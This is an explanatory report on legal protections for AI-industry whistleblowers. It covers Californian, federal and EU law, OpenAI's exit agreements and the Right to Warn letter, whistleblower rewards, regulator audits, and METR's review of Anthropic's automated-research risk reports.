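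The bill's most important clause concerns a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This covers the poor response rather than the danger itself, which makes it slightly narrower than most summaries of the bill suggest. An employee who reports a danger on the day she finds it might have to argue that the company was already failing to respond. The bill also protects reports of violations of federal law, but not of state law, so a report that a company had breached SB 53 would have to qualify for protection on other grounds.

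Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee that day. BillTrack50 shows no later action, although the bill has three Republican and four Democratic sponsors. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton University's CITP, notes that Congress has repeatedly passed whistleblower laws for single industries before, including one for nuclear energy in 1978 and a later one for airlines.

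Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, then tried to attach nearly the same text to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although they praise the amendment for adding them. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the proposal as amendment 6115, one of more than two hundred filed that day. It was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but had not debated it.

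On 23 July, Senate leaders withdrew the motion to take up the defence bill, according to BillTrack50, so the Senate did not vote on the amendment that month. Negotiators can still put such a provision into the final bill. A new text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The amendment's filing in June doesn't establish whether that version includes its protections. Senators could also try again next year.

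The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan proposal that was still a draft in August 2026, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues say that, like the other two proposals, it protects reports made inside and outside the company and requires only that the whistleblower have a reasonable belief. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three and call the draft a step forward only "to an extent".

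### The European rules

Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. The European AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The Directive protects more people than any of the American texts, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. It also lets workers report to an authority without telling their employer first.

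The directive is closer in subject matter to section 1102.5 than to Grassley's bill, because it protects reports of breaches. It defines a breach slightly more broadly than section 1102.5 does, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. Member states can protect other reports too. Irish law, for example, also protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is in danger.

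One of the AI Act's prohibitions might be relevant to the halted study. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A researcher who had watched teenagers lose sleep talking to a chatbot designed to prolong conversations could reasonably suspect a breach. Her case would be weaker if the teenagers stayed up only because they enjoyed the chatbot, since an enjoyable product doesn't necessarily exploit anyone.

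### Catastrophic risk or substantial danger

SB 53 and Grassley's bill describe danger in almost the same words. SB 53 requires the danger to be "specific and substantial" but adds that it must result from a catastrophic risk. This excludes dangers too small, or of the wrong kind, to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

LawAI gives the example of a company whose model provides excellent instructions for making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The company hides the test results and lies about them. LawAI concluded that the draft of SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported this, and the same seems true of the final act. The act's list of weapons does not include conventional explosives, and its ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk.

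Supporters of the higher threshold can argue that it is clear and politically achievable. LawAI thinks SB 53 was drafted to minimise controversy, and some prominent opponents of the earlier bill, SB 1047, accepted it. Employers also have reason to fear trivial claims under a looser test. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably harm some of them, so an employee could describe almost any product decision as a danger to public health. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could email a safety concern to her manager and later call the firing retaliation.

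The phrase "substantial and specific danger" has long been part of the law for federal employees, so courts have already had to limit what it covers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court heard the case of a US Park Police chief who lost her post after telling *The Washington Post* that her force was too small to keep people safe. The court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.

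This test would screen out many trivial complaints, but it might also screen out some of the warnings that AI safety researchers most want to give. A researcher who believes that the next generation of models could escape human control is describing a grave danger, but a court might find it speculative. A disclosure about the halted study would be more likely to pass, because the researchers measured harm that had already happened. The lower threshold may therefore help people who study ordinary users at least as much as those who study catastrophic risks.

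Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have never required a catastrophe under this standard, and that workers shouldn't have to identify a broken law before warning the government. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reported the danger to a public body. SB 53 might have protected her if she worked on safety, since an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk exists. But California's emergency office later decided that the break-in itself fell below the act's threshold for an incident, and she would have had to risk her job in the hope that a judge would view her warning differently.

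Workers in New York and Illinois already have the broader protection. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception among the states, but LawAI explains that Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. AI companies with staff in those two states already operate under this standard, so they could use examples from there to support their warning about trivial claims.

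Trade secrets are a more serious concern. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it. Both problems depend mainly on who receives the information, so a legislature can keep the broad definition of danger and restrict the recipients. LawAI suggests a government office or hotline equipped to handle secrets. That would reassure companies, but if it were the only protected route, the law would not cover disclosures to Congress, where Frances Haugen, Arturo Béjar and Jason Sattizahn all took their evidence about Meta.

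Grassley's bill may leave whistleblowers open to trade-secret suits. Since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and does not mention trade secrets. If an employee gave a regulator confidential test results about a danger that broke no law, the company might be able to sue her over the documents. Congress could fix this by extending the 2016 immunity to every report the bill covers.

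### What a worker can recover

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for speaking up, so it matters a great deal who has to prove the reason. Both Californian laws and Grassley's bill split the burden of proof in the same way. The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision, which is the ordinary civil standard. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

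This division of proof helps workers a great deal. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court applied the same test to a bank analyst and held that he did not have to prove that his employer meant to punish him. The division of proof would also matter in a dispute like the one over the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, because the company holds most of the records. The EU directive goes further by presuming retaliation once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm. The employer then has to justify what it did.

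SB 53's distinctive remedy is a fast, temporary court order. A judge can order a company to stop retaliating if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force while the company appeals. But Bloomberg Government's two lawyers object that the act, unlike other California whistleblower laws, doesn't expressly let workers recover lost pay or compensation for distress. They are right about the text, but the gap may be smaller in practice because SB 53 leaves other remedies available, and California courts have long allowed damages when an employer fires someone in violation of public policy.

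Under Grassley's bill, a worker would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure from the airline whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A researcher earning $200,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would have lost $300,000 in pay. If she won, the bill would entitle her to double that amount, $600,000, plus interest and damages. She could also return to her old job, although she might not want to after a public fight.

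### The halted study: telling a manager

Suppose the researcher is an employee in San Francisco whose job is to study teenagers' wellbeing. She writes to her manager that the company should restart the experiment and warn parents.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports that her company stopped a study of its chatbot's harm to teenagers. Her job does not involve critical safety incidents, the harm is not a catastrophic risk, and stopping the study breached none of the act's rules. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects her only if she reasonably believes the company has broken some other law. If the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers, she could point to the laws against deceiving consumers. If it had said nothing about their safety, she would probably have no protection under either statute.

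The federal bill would probably cover her, because managers arguably fail to respond to a danger when they learn that a product is associated with thoughts of self-harm and then stop the research. She would already have a good claim if she worked in the company's Chicago or New York office. In Dublin, Irish law would protect her for reporting a danger to health, even if the company had not breached the AI Act.

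How she words the message could decide a later case in San Francisco, because section 1102.5 requires her to identify a possible legal violation. "Our advertisements tell parents this is safe, and our own data contradict them" does that, while "We should look into this again" reads like ordinary scientific disagreement.

### Telling a regulator

Her manager does nothing, so she sends the results to the Federal Trade Commission. Section 1102.5 protects a report to any government agency, but only if it concerns a suspected violation of law. She would therefore be protected again if she had the false advertisement to report, but still not if the results showed only a lawful danger.

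If the company is publicly traded, the researcher may have another route. Bloomberg Government notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees of such companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules. Haugen took Meta's research to the Securities and Exchange Commission as well as to Congress. The researcher could do the same if her company had told investors that it knew of no serious harm to young users, but an accusation would be harder to make if the company had told them nothing about teenagers.

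Grassley's bill would protect her report to the commission, to another regulator or to any member of Congress. New York's law also covers reports to public bodies. It normally requires an employee to try to alert her employer first, with exceptions that include conduct likely to endanger a child's welfare.

She should be careful about what she sends the commission. A short description of the experiment and its result might be enough for it to demand the rest. The full dataset could contain trade secrets and private information about thousands of children, and sending it would give the company a separate reason to discipline her.

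### Telling a journalist

A researcher may call a newspaper if the commission announces nothing for months. Neither Californian statute lists journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures, nor does Grassley's bill. *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) criticises American law for this, arguing that protection should depend on the warning and not on who hears it.

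*Tides v. Boeing* (2011) shows how a court might treat an AI company employee who goes to the press. Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems in the company's financial controls. They argued that a news story could bring the problems to the government's attention. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports only to the recipients it names. Grassley's bill has a very similar list, so judges would probably read it the same way.

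Government employees have more freedom to take warnings to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was cancelling marshals' protection of some long flights shortly after it had warned of a hijacking plot. The agency fired him, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that whistleblower law could protect his disclosure. Grassley's bill uses the same definition of danger as the law for government employees, but it doesn't include their right to go to the press.

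The difference exists because a regulator can keep a trade secret or the details of a dangerous ability confidential, while a newspaper has no duty to do so. But the halted study's finding is neither a trade secret nor a detail of a dangerous ability, so a legislature could protect public disclosure of harm to users while still excluding technical details of models.

The EU directive offers workable protection for going to the press. In Dublin, the researcher could do so over a suspected breach of the AI Act if she had first told the authorities and they had not taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or up to six in a complicated case. She could go public at once if she had reasonable grounds to think the danger was imminent or obvious, for example because it threatened irreversible harm. A rise in thoughts of self-harm among teenagers might meet that test.

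In San Francisco, her earlier reports would keep whatever protection they had. But if the company fired her the day after the article appeared, it could say it fired her for the interview, and the interview might be enough to meet the clear and convincing evidence standard.

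## Contracts, money and advice: what decides whether insiders speak

Contracts can deter people from speaking even when the law protects them. The researcher in the halted-study example probably signed a promise to keep the company's research secret on her first day at work. A statute may override that promise when she writes to a regulator, but she would have to know this, trust it and perhaps risk her savings.

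### How the clauses work

A confidentiality clause forbids an employee from sharing non-public information, such as the finding that teenagers slept worse. A non-disparagement agreement also bars criticism based on public information. A former employee could break one by telling a reporter that the company neglects teenagers, even if she cited only newspaper articles.

Some contracts make money conditional on silence. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, over several years. Staff at a private company can't sell their equity on a stock exchange and usually have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. The company can punish a critic by cancelling her equity or, less visibly, by leaving her out of the sale.

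An arbitration clause sends future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause doesn't stop an employee from reporting a danger, but if the company fires her for it, she gets no jury and little chance to appeal, and the evidence about her warning usually stays private. Employers argue that arbitration is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, which can matter to someone who has just lost her salary.

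American courts generally let adults sign away their rights. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, as LawAI explains, but nobody can be sure in advance that a particular judge will, so even an unenforceable clause can frighten people into silence. The company may not intend this, since its lawyers may write a very broad clause just to be safe.

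### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

Documents that Vox obtained show how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign its exit papers. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. In at least two cases the papers expired after seven days, and when one person asked for another week to review them, OpenAI held to the deadline. Another departing employee refused to sign and sought a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that it would exclude him from future tender offers.

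Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He resigned in 2024 and would not sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

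Sam Altman apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found that Altman had signed papers in April 2023 giving the company broad power to cancel equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because he may not have studied every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month before the story.

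Within days OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had made a matching promise not to criticise them. Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. If Altman was right, no one ever lost a share because of the threat. It may still have kept people quiet for five years, since those who signed and said nothing left no record of what they would have said.

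### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them signed as current or former OpenAI staff and two as current or former staff of Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

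- Make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and never punish such criticism by withholding money that a person has already earned.
- Set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

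The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself that the other routes had failed, and nobody can recall a document once it is public. The signatories conceded that staff should first use an anonymous process if the company has an adequate one, and that they should not reveal more than necessary.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, also distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines a trade secret as information that would help a rival copy a system, and confidential information as anything non-public, such as an internal argument about safety. By these definitions, the halted study would be confidential but not a trade secret.

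The signatories made few specific allegations in public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a newspaper article about the letter was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The agreements may explain why the group said so little, but its members may also have been worried mainly about future dangers and had little past misconduct to report. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that Jacob Hilton, another signatory, credited OpenAI with changing its exit terms but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

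Whistleblowers then took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their letter of 1 July 2024, in which they urged the agency to enforce its rules "swiftly and aggressively". They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to seek its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. A month later Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

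### Clauses the law overrides

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can impose a penalty for restrictive wording alone. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had stopped from reporting.

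Private companies must obey the rule too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up SEC whistleblower rewards. But the rule protects only reports about securities violations.

Other laws make a clause void, so courts won't enforce it. LawAI recommends the wording of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which employees cannot waive their whistleblower rights in any agreement or condition of employment. Voiding a clause is weaker than penalizing it in one respect, because a company can leave the void clause in its contracts and an employee who never consults a lawyer may go on obeying it. In California, SB 53 bans contracts that block protected reports, and another law, in force since 2022, requires many exit agreements to state that workers may discuss unlawful acts in the workplace.

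Arbitration is harder for states to restrict. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California law against making arbitration a condition of employment, because federal arbitration law overrides it. Congress can make exceptions, and in 2022 it let people who allege sexual harassment take their employer to court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that all three federal AI whistleblower proposals would bar arbitration clauses signed before a dispute arises.

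These remedies free an employee to make a report only if a statute protects it. If the halted study broke no law and the researcher works in San Francisco, her confidentiality agreement probably still binds her.

### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. Under the current version (OpenAI, 2026), staff may report to any outside authority, for example through the California attorney general's hotline, without telling the company first. They can also use an anonymous internal line. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days.

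The policy partly meets the signatories' first two requests, but it includes no independent expert organisation. It also treats leaks to the media as misconduct, though its appendix for the European Union states that the law there sometimes protects people who go public. A safety concern gets a lighter process than an accusation of misconduct. OpenAI's compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this check is not a formal investigation. In the halted-study example, the team could close the case after concluding that suitable managers had stopped the experiment knowing all the facts.

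The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger protections, had criticised OpenAI's earlier policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive at any frontier company. The policy still doesn't mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires or explain how staff can appeal. AIWI also warns that a promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding if the employment contract lets the company dismiss people at will. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that someone who loses her job may also lose large future payouts, so a company can make speaking up expensive even without an exit agreement.

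Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the executive responsible for that plan, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. By July 2026 Anthropic listed two other channels, one for emergencies and one for general safety suggestions. A study of teenagers' sleep would probably fall outside the anonymous channel. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, and one of its founders said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

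AIWI found in December 2025 that four of the six major companies it tracked had not published a whistleblowing policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 10, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Those scores predate the new OpenAI and Anthropic policies. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, endorse SB 53.

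### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for evidence of what makes people speak. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 facts from interviews and press reports. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range. For example, "57–67%" for retaliation means that 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered it and up to three more may have.

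| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motives, at least in part | at least 87% |
| A grudge | at least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside | at least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |

At least 43% of them had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. A ban on retaliation does not address that doubt. To reduce it, an authority has to show that it follows up on reports, which also requires staff who understand the reports.

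Beri and Baker acknowledge that the low figure for anonymity probably reflects the lists they used, because named whistleblowers make better news stories. The same bias may inflate the figure for retaliation, since a dismissal helps to make a case famous. The sample also includes only people who spoke up and were heard. Beri and Baker noted what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but the sources usually contained little about them.

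That gap matters most for policy, because a new protection or reward is meant to persuade people who would otherwise stay silent, and they may differ from the 30 who spoke anyway. The sample also differs from the AI industry. In 43% of the cases the accused organisation was part of a government, and intelligence was the most common field. The study is good evidence that conscience can move people to take large personal risks, but much weaker evidence of how often retaliation happens.

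### Paying for reports

Since 2010, US law has let the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Beri and Baker want a similar scheme for AI. Money played a modest role for the 30 whistleblowers they studied, but only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of how offering rewards would affect people. They also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had conflicting results on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

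Critics worry that rewards attract weak claims, but the SEC's figures support this less than they first seem to. In the 2024 fiscal year the agency received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people, or one for every 530 tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, and without those the ratio is about one in 230. Both ratios are rough because the SEC usually pays years after a tip arrives.

A weak tip does little harm to an innocent company if the regulator rejects it. Beri and Baker argue that the danger is false tips that succeed, because a company that expects a fine whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. Rejected tips still take up the regulator's time. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sift the SEC's tips. At the 2024 volume, that is at least 500 tips per person. The work might be harder for an AI office, since few officials can tell a dangerous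 test result from a misread one.

The size of the awards is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, about a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. Under the SEC's threshold, a single such penalty would earn the whistleblower nothing. Beri and Baker therefore suggest larger penalties or a larger share, but less than the whole penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could arrange a violation and split the profit.

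The researcher from the halted study would receive nothing from an award set as a percentage of the penalty if her company broke no law, because there would be no penalty to share. A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum for information about serious dangers, but an official would then have to decide what each warning was worth.

### Where to report, and whom to ask first

The EU AI Office's anonymous reporting tool lets people write in any official EU language and attach documents. It encrypts each report and gives the sender a private inbox, where they can answer officials' questions and follow progress without giving their name. The tool opened in November 2025, eight months before the AI Act's protection against retaliation was due to take effect, so early users had to rely more on anonymity than on the law.

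Encryption may not protect a whistleblower's identity when only a few people know the information reported. If eight researchers worked on the halted study, a report that describes it leaves the company with eight suspects. Two of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity later lost it. A safer first report might ask the regulator to demand records of every experiment on users under 18, without saying which one matters.

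Most people report inside the company first, which may be the riskier choice. AIWI cites SEC data from 2021 in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, while people who did so accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different populations, so they can't be combined into a reliable estimate of the added risk. If they described the same population, people who started internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. A higher risk would make sense, because an employer can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about, and people who went straight to the SEC could do so anonymously through a lawyer.

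The order of reports can also change a person's rights. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower rewards, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Someone who told only her manager would have to rely on other laws. AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise anything serious. A company's own lawyers work for the company, even if they are helpful and sincere.

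A lawyer may not be able to judge whether the science supports the concern. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, an insider can anonymously question independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask whether a six-week randomised trial is long enough for a rise in thoughts of self-harm to be taken seriously, without mentioning chatbots. AIWI also offers grants towards legal defence and connects people with lawyers who work for free. For those who first want to know what the law requires of their employer, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for staff at AI companies.

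## Who checks the reports, and what happens when they are wrong

When a company files a safety report, the regulator usually has nothing to compare it with. An employee who knows the report omits a study can tell the regulator if she is willing to risk her job. Otherwise the regulator has to demand the company's records, require an audit, or find outside experts who have seen more than the report contains.

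### How a regulator could find an omission

California's attorney general can subpoena records during an investigation, and because SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, the state could see what a company had removed. If the attorney general requested every "catastrophic risk assessment", a company could leave out an informal test that nobody had called an assessment. Describing the records a study leaves behind is safer. Companies use software to assign users to product tests, so a regulator looking for something like the halted study could ask for a list of all tests that included users under 18 and a survey about mood or sleep.

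Since August 2026, the European AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

The Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028, whether or not the regulator suspects a problem. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The company must provide everything the audit reasonably needs, but it may require the auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. State officials can ask to see the rest.

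These audits check only procedure, so they won't show whether a company's models are safe. If the company's framework never mentions a certain kind of test, the auditor has little reason to ask whether the company ran one.

Insiders' accounts can help a regulator decide where to look. When OpenAI employees told Reuters that colleagues had known about the wiki incident for weeks, they gave investigators a reason to ask about those weeks and request messages sent during them. Memories and opinions are less useful for establishing how large a danger is, so the regulator still needs the records.

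Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claims by measuring its product. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads and found that the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in official laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, it admitted that its software detected the tests. Outsiders can't test an AI model this way if the company uses it only internally.

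### SB 53's first year

Companies publish their frameworks and release reports on their websites, where anyone can compare promises with conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The dispute shows that publishing a framework helps outsiders hold a company to it, but also that loose wording helps the company defend itself.

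Under SB 53's default schedule, a large developer would have had to send California's emergency office about three confidential summaries of the risks from internal models by December 2026. The public can't tell which companies sent them or how much they contained. The state may not know which companies should have sent them either, because the law has no register of covered companies like the ones New York and Illinois are setting up.

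California also gave the attorney general, who enforces the law, little power to settle what it means. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general write binding rules on the law's definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes for the legislature to make, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. If a company and the attorney general disagree about a term such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", they may have to wait for a judge or a new law to settle it.

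The attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53, although his investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face continues. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" in their November 2026 study. They want California to increase the number of people and organisations able to test models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

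Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the study, but they suggest that few people are able to check the companies' reports, and the state is competing with the companies to hire them.

### What a violation costs

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only large developers can incur one. They can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow their own framework.

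The smallest company in that group has annual revenue of just over $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of its annual revenue, or 17.5 hours of revenue. A company with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion takes in $1 million every 2.6 minutes. If it sent none of its four quarterly summaries in a year, and a court treated each as a separate violation, it could owe $4 million, or about ten minutes of revenue.

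New York can fine developers up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Meta's size, 3% is about $6 billion.

A small fine can still matter if the finding behind it embarrasses the company, worries its investors or helps families who are suing it. But a company that expects a true report to delay a profitable model would save far more by filing a false one than California could fine it. Volkswagen's case suggests that companies respond more to a regulator that can hold up their products than to fines, but SB 53 doesn't give California the power to hold up a model.

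### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

The best recent evidence of what an outside checker can add comes from voluntary reviews. Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. For two of them, METR reviewed the section on the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that new abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report in May and found that its evidence did not support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A reader with only the public report would not have found this error. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions from METR and shared a draft of an internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR still accepted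 the report's conclusion because later tests and experience with the model supported it.

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

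The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty. Its fault was that it left out how close the estimate was to a line that mattered. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

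METR also made its own estimate. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Their best estimate was that the pace had roughly doubled, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

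That estimate rests partly on scores that combine many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing them give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, and the rest to causes such as hiring. Its "twice" includes those other causes, which the factor of two in Anthropic's report left out, so it doesn't by itself prove the August statement wrong.

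METR also had interviews and internal records, which helped it avoid taking employees' impressions too literally. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that an experiment someone can now set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and people may learn nothing from it.

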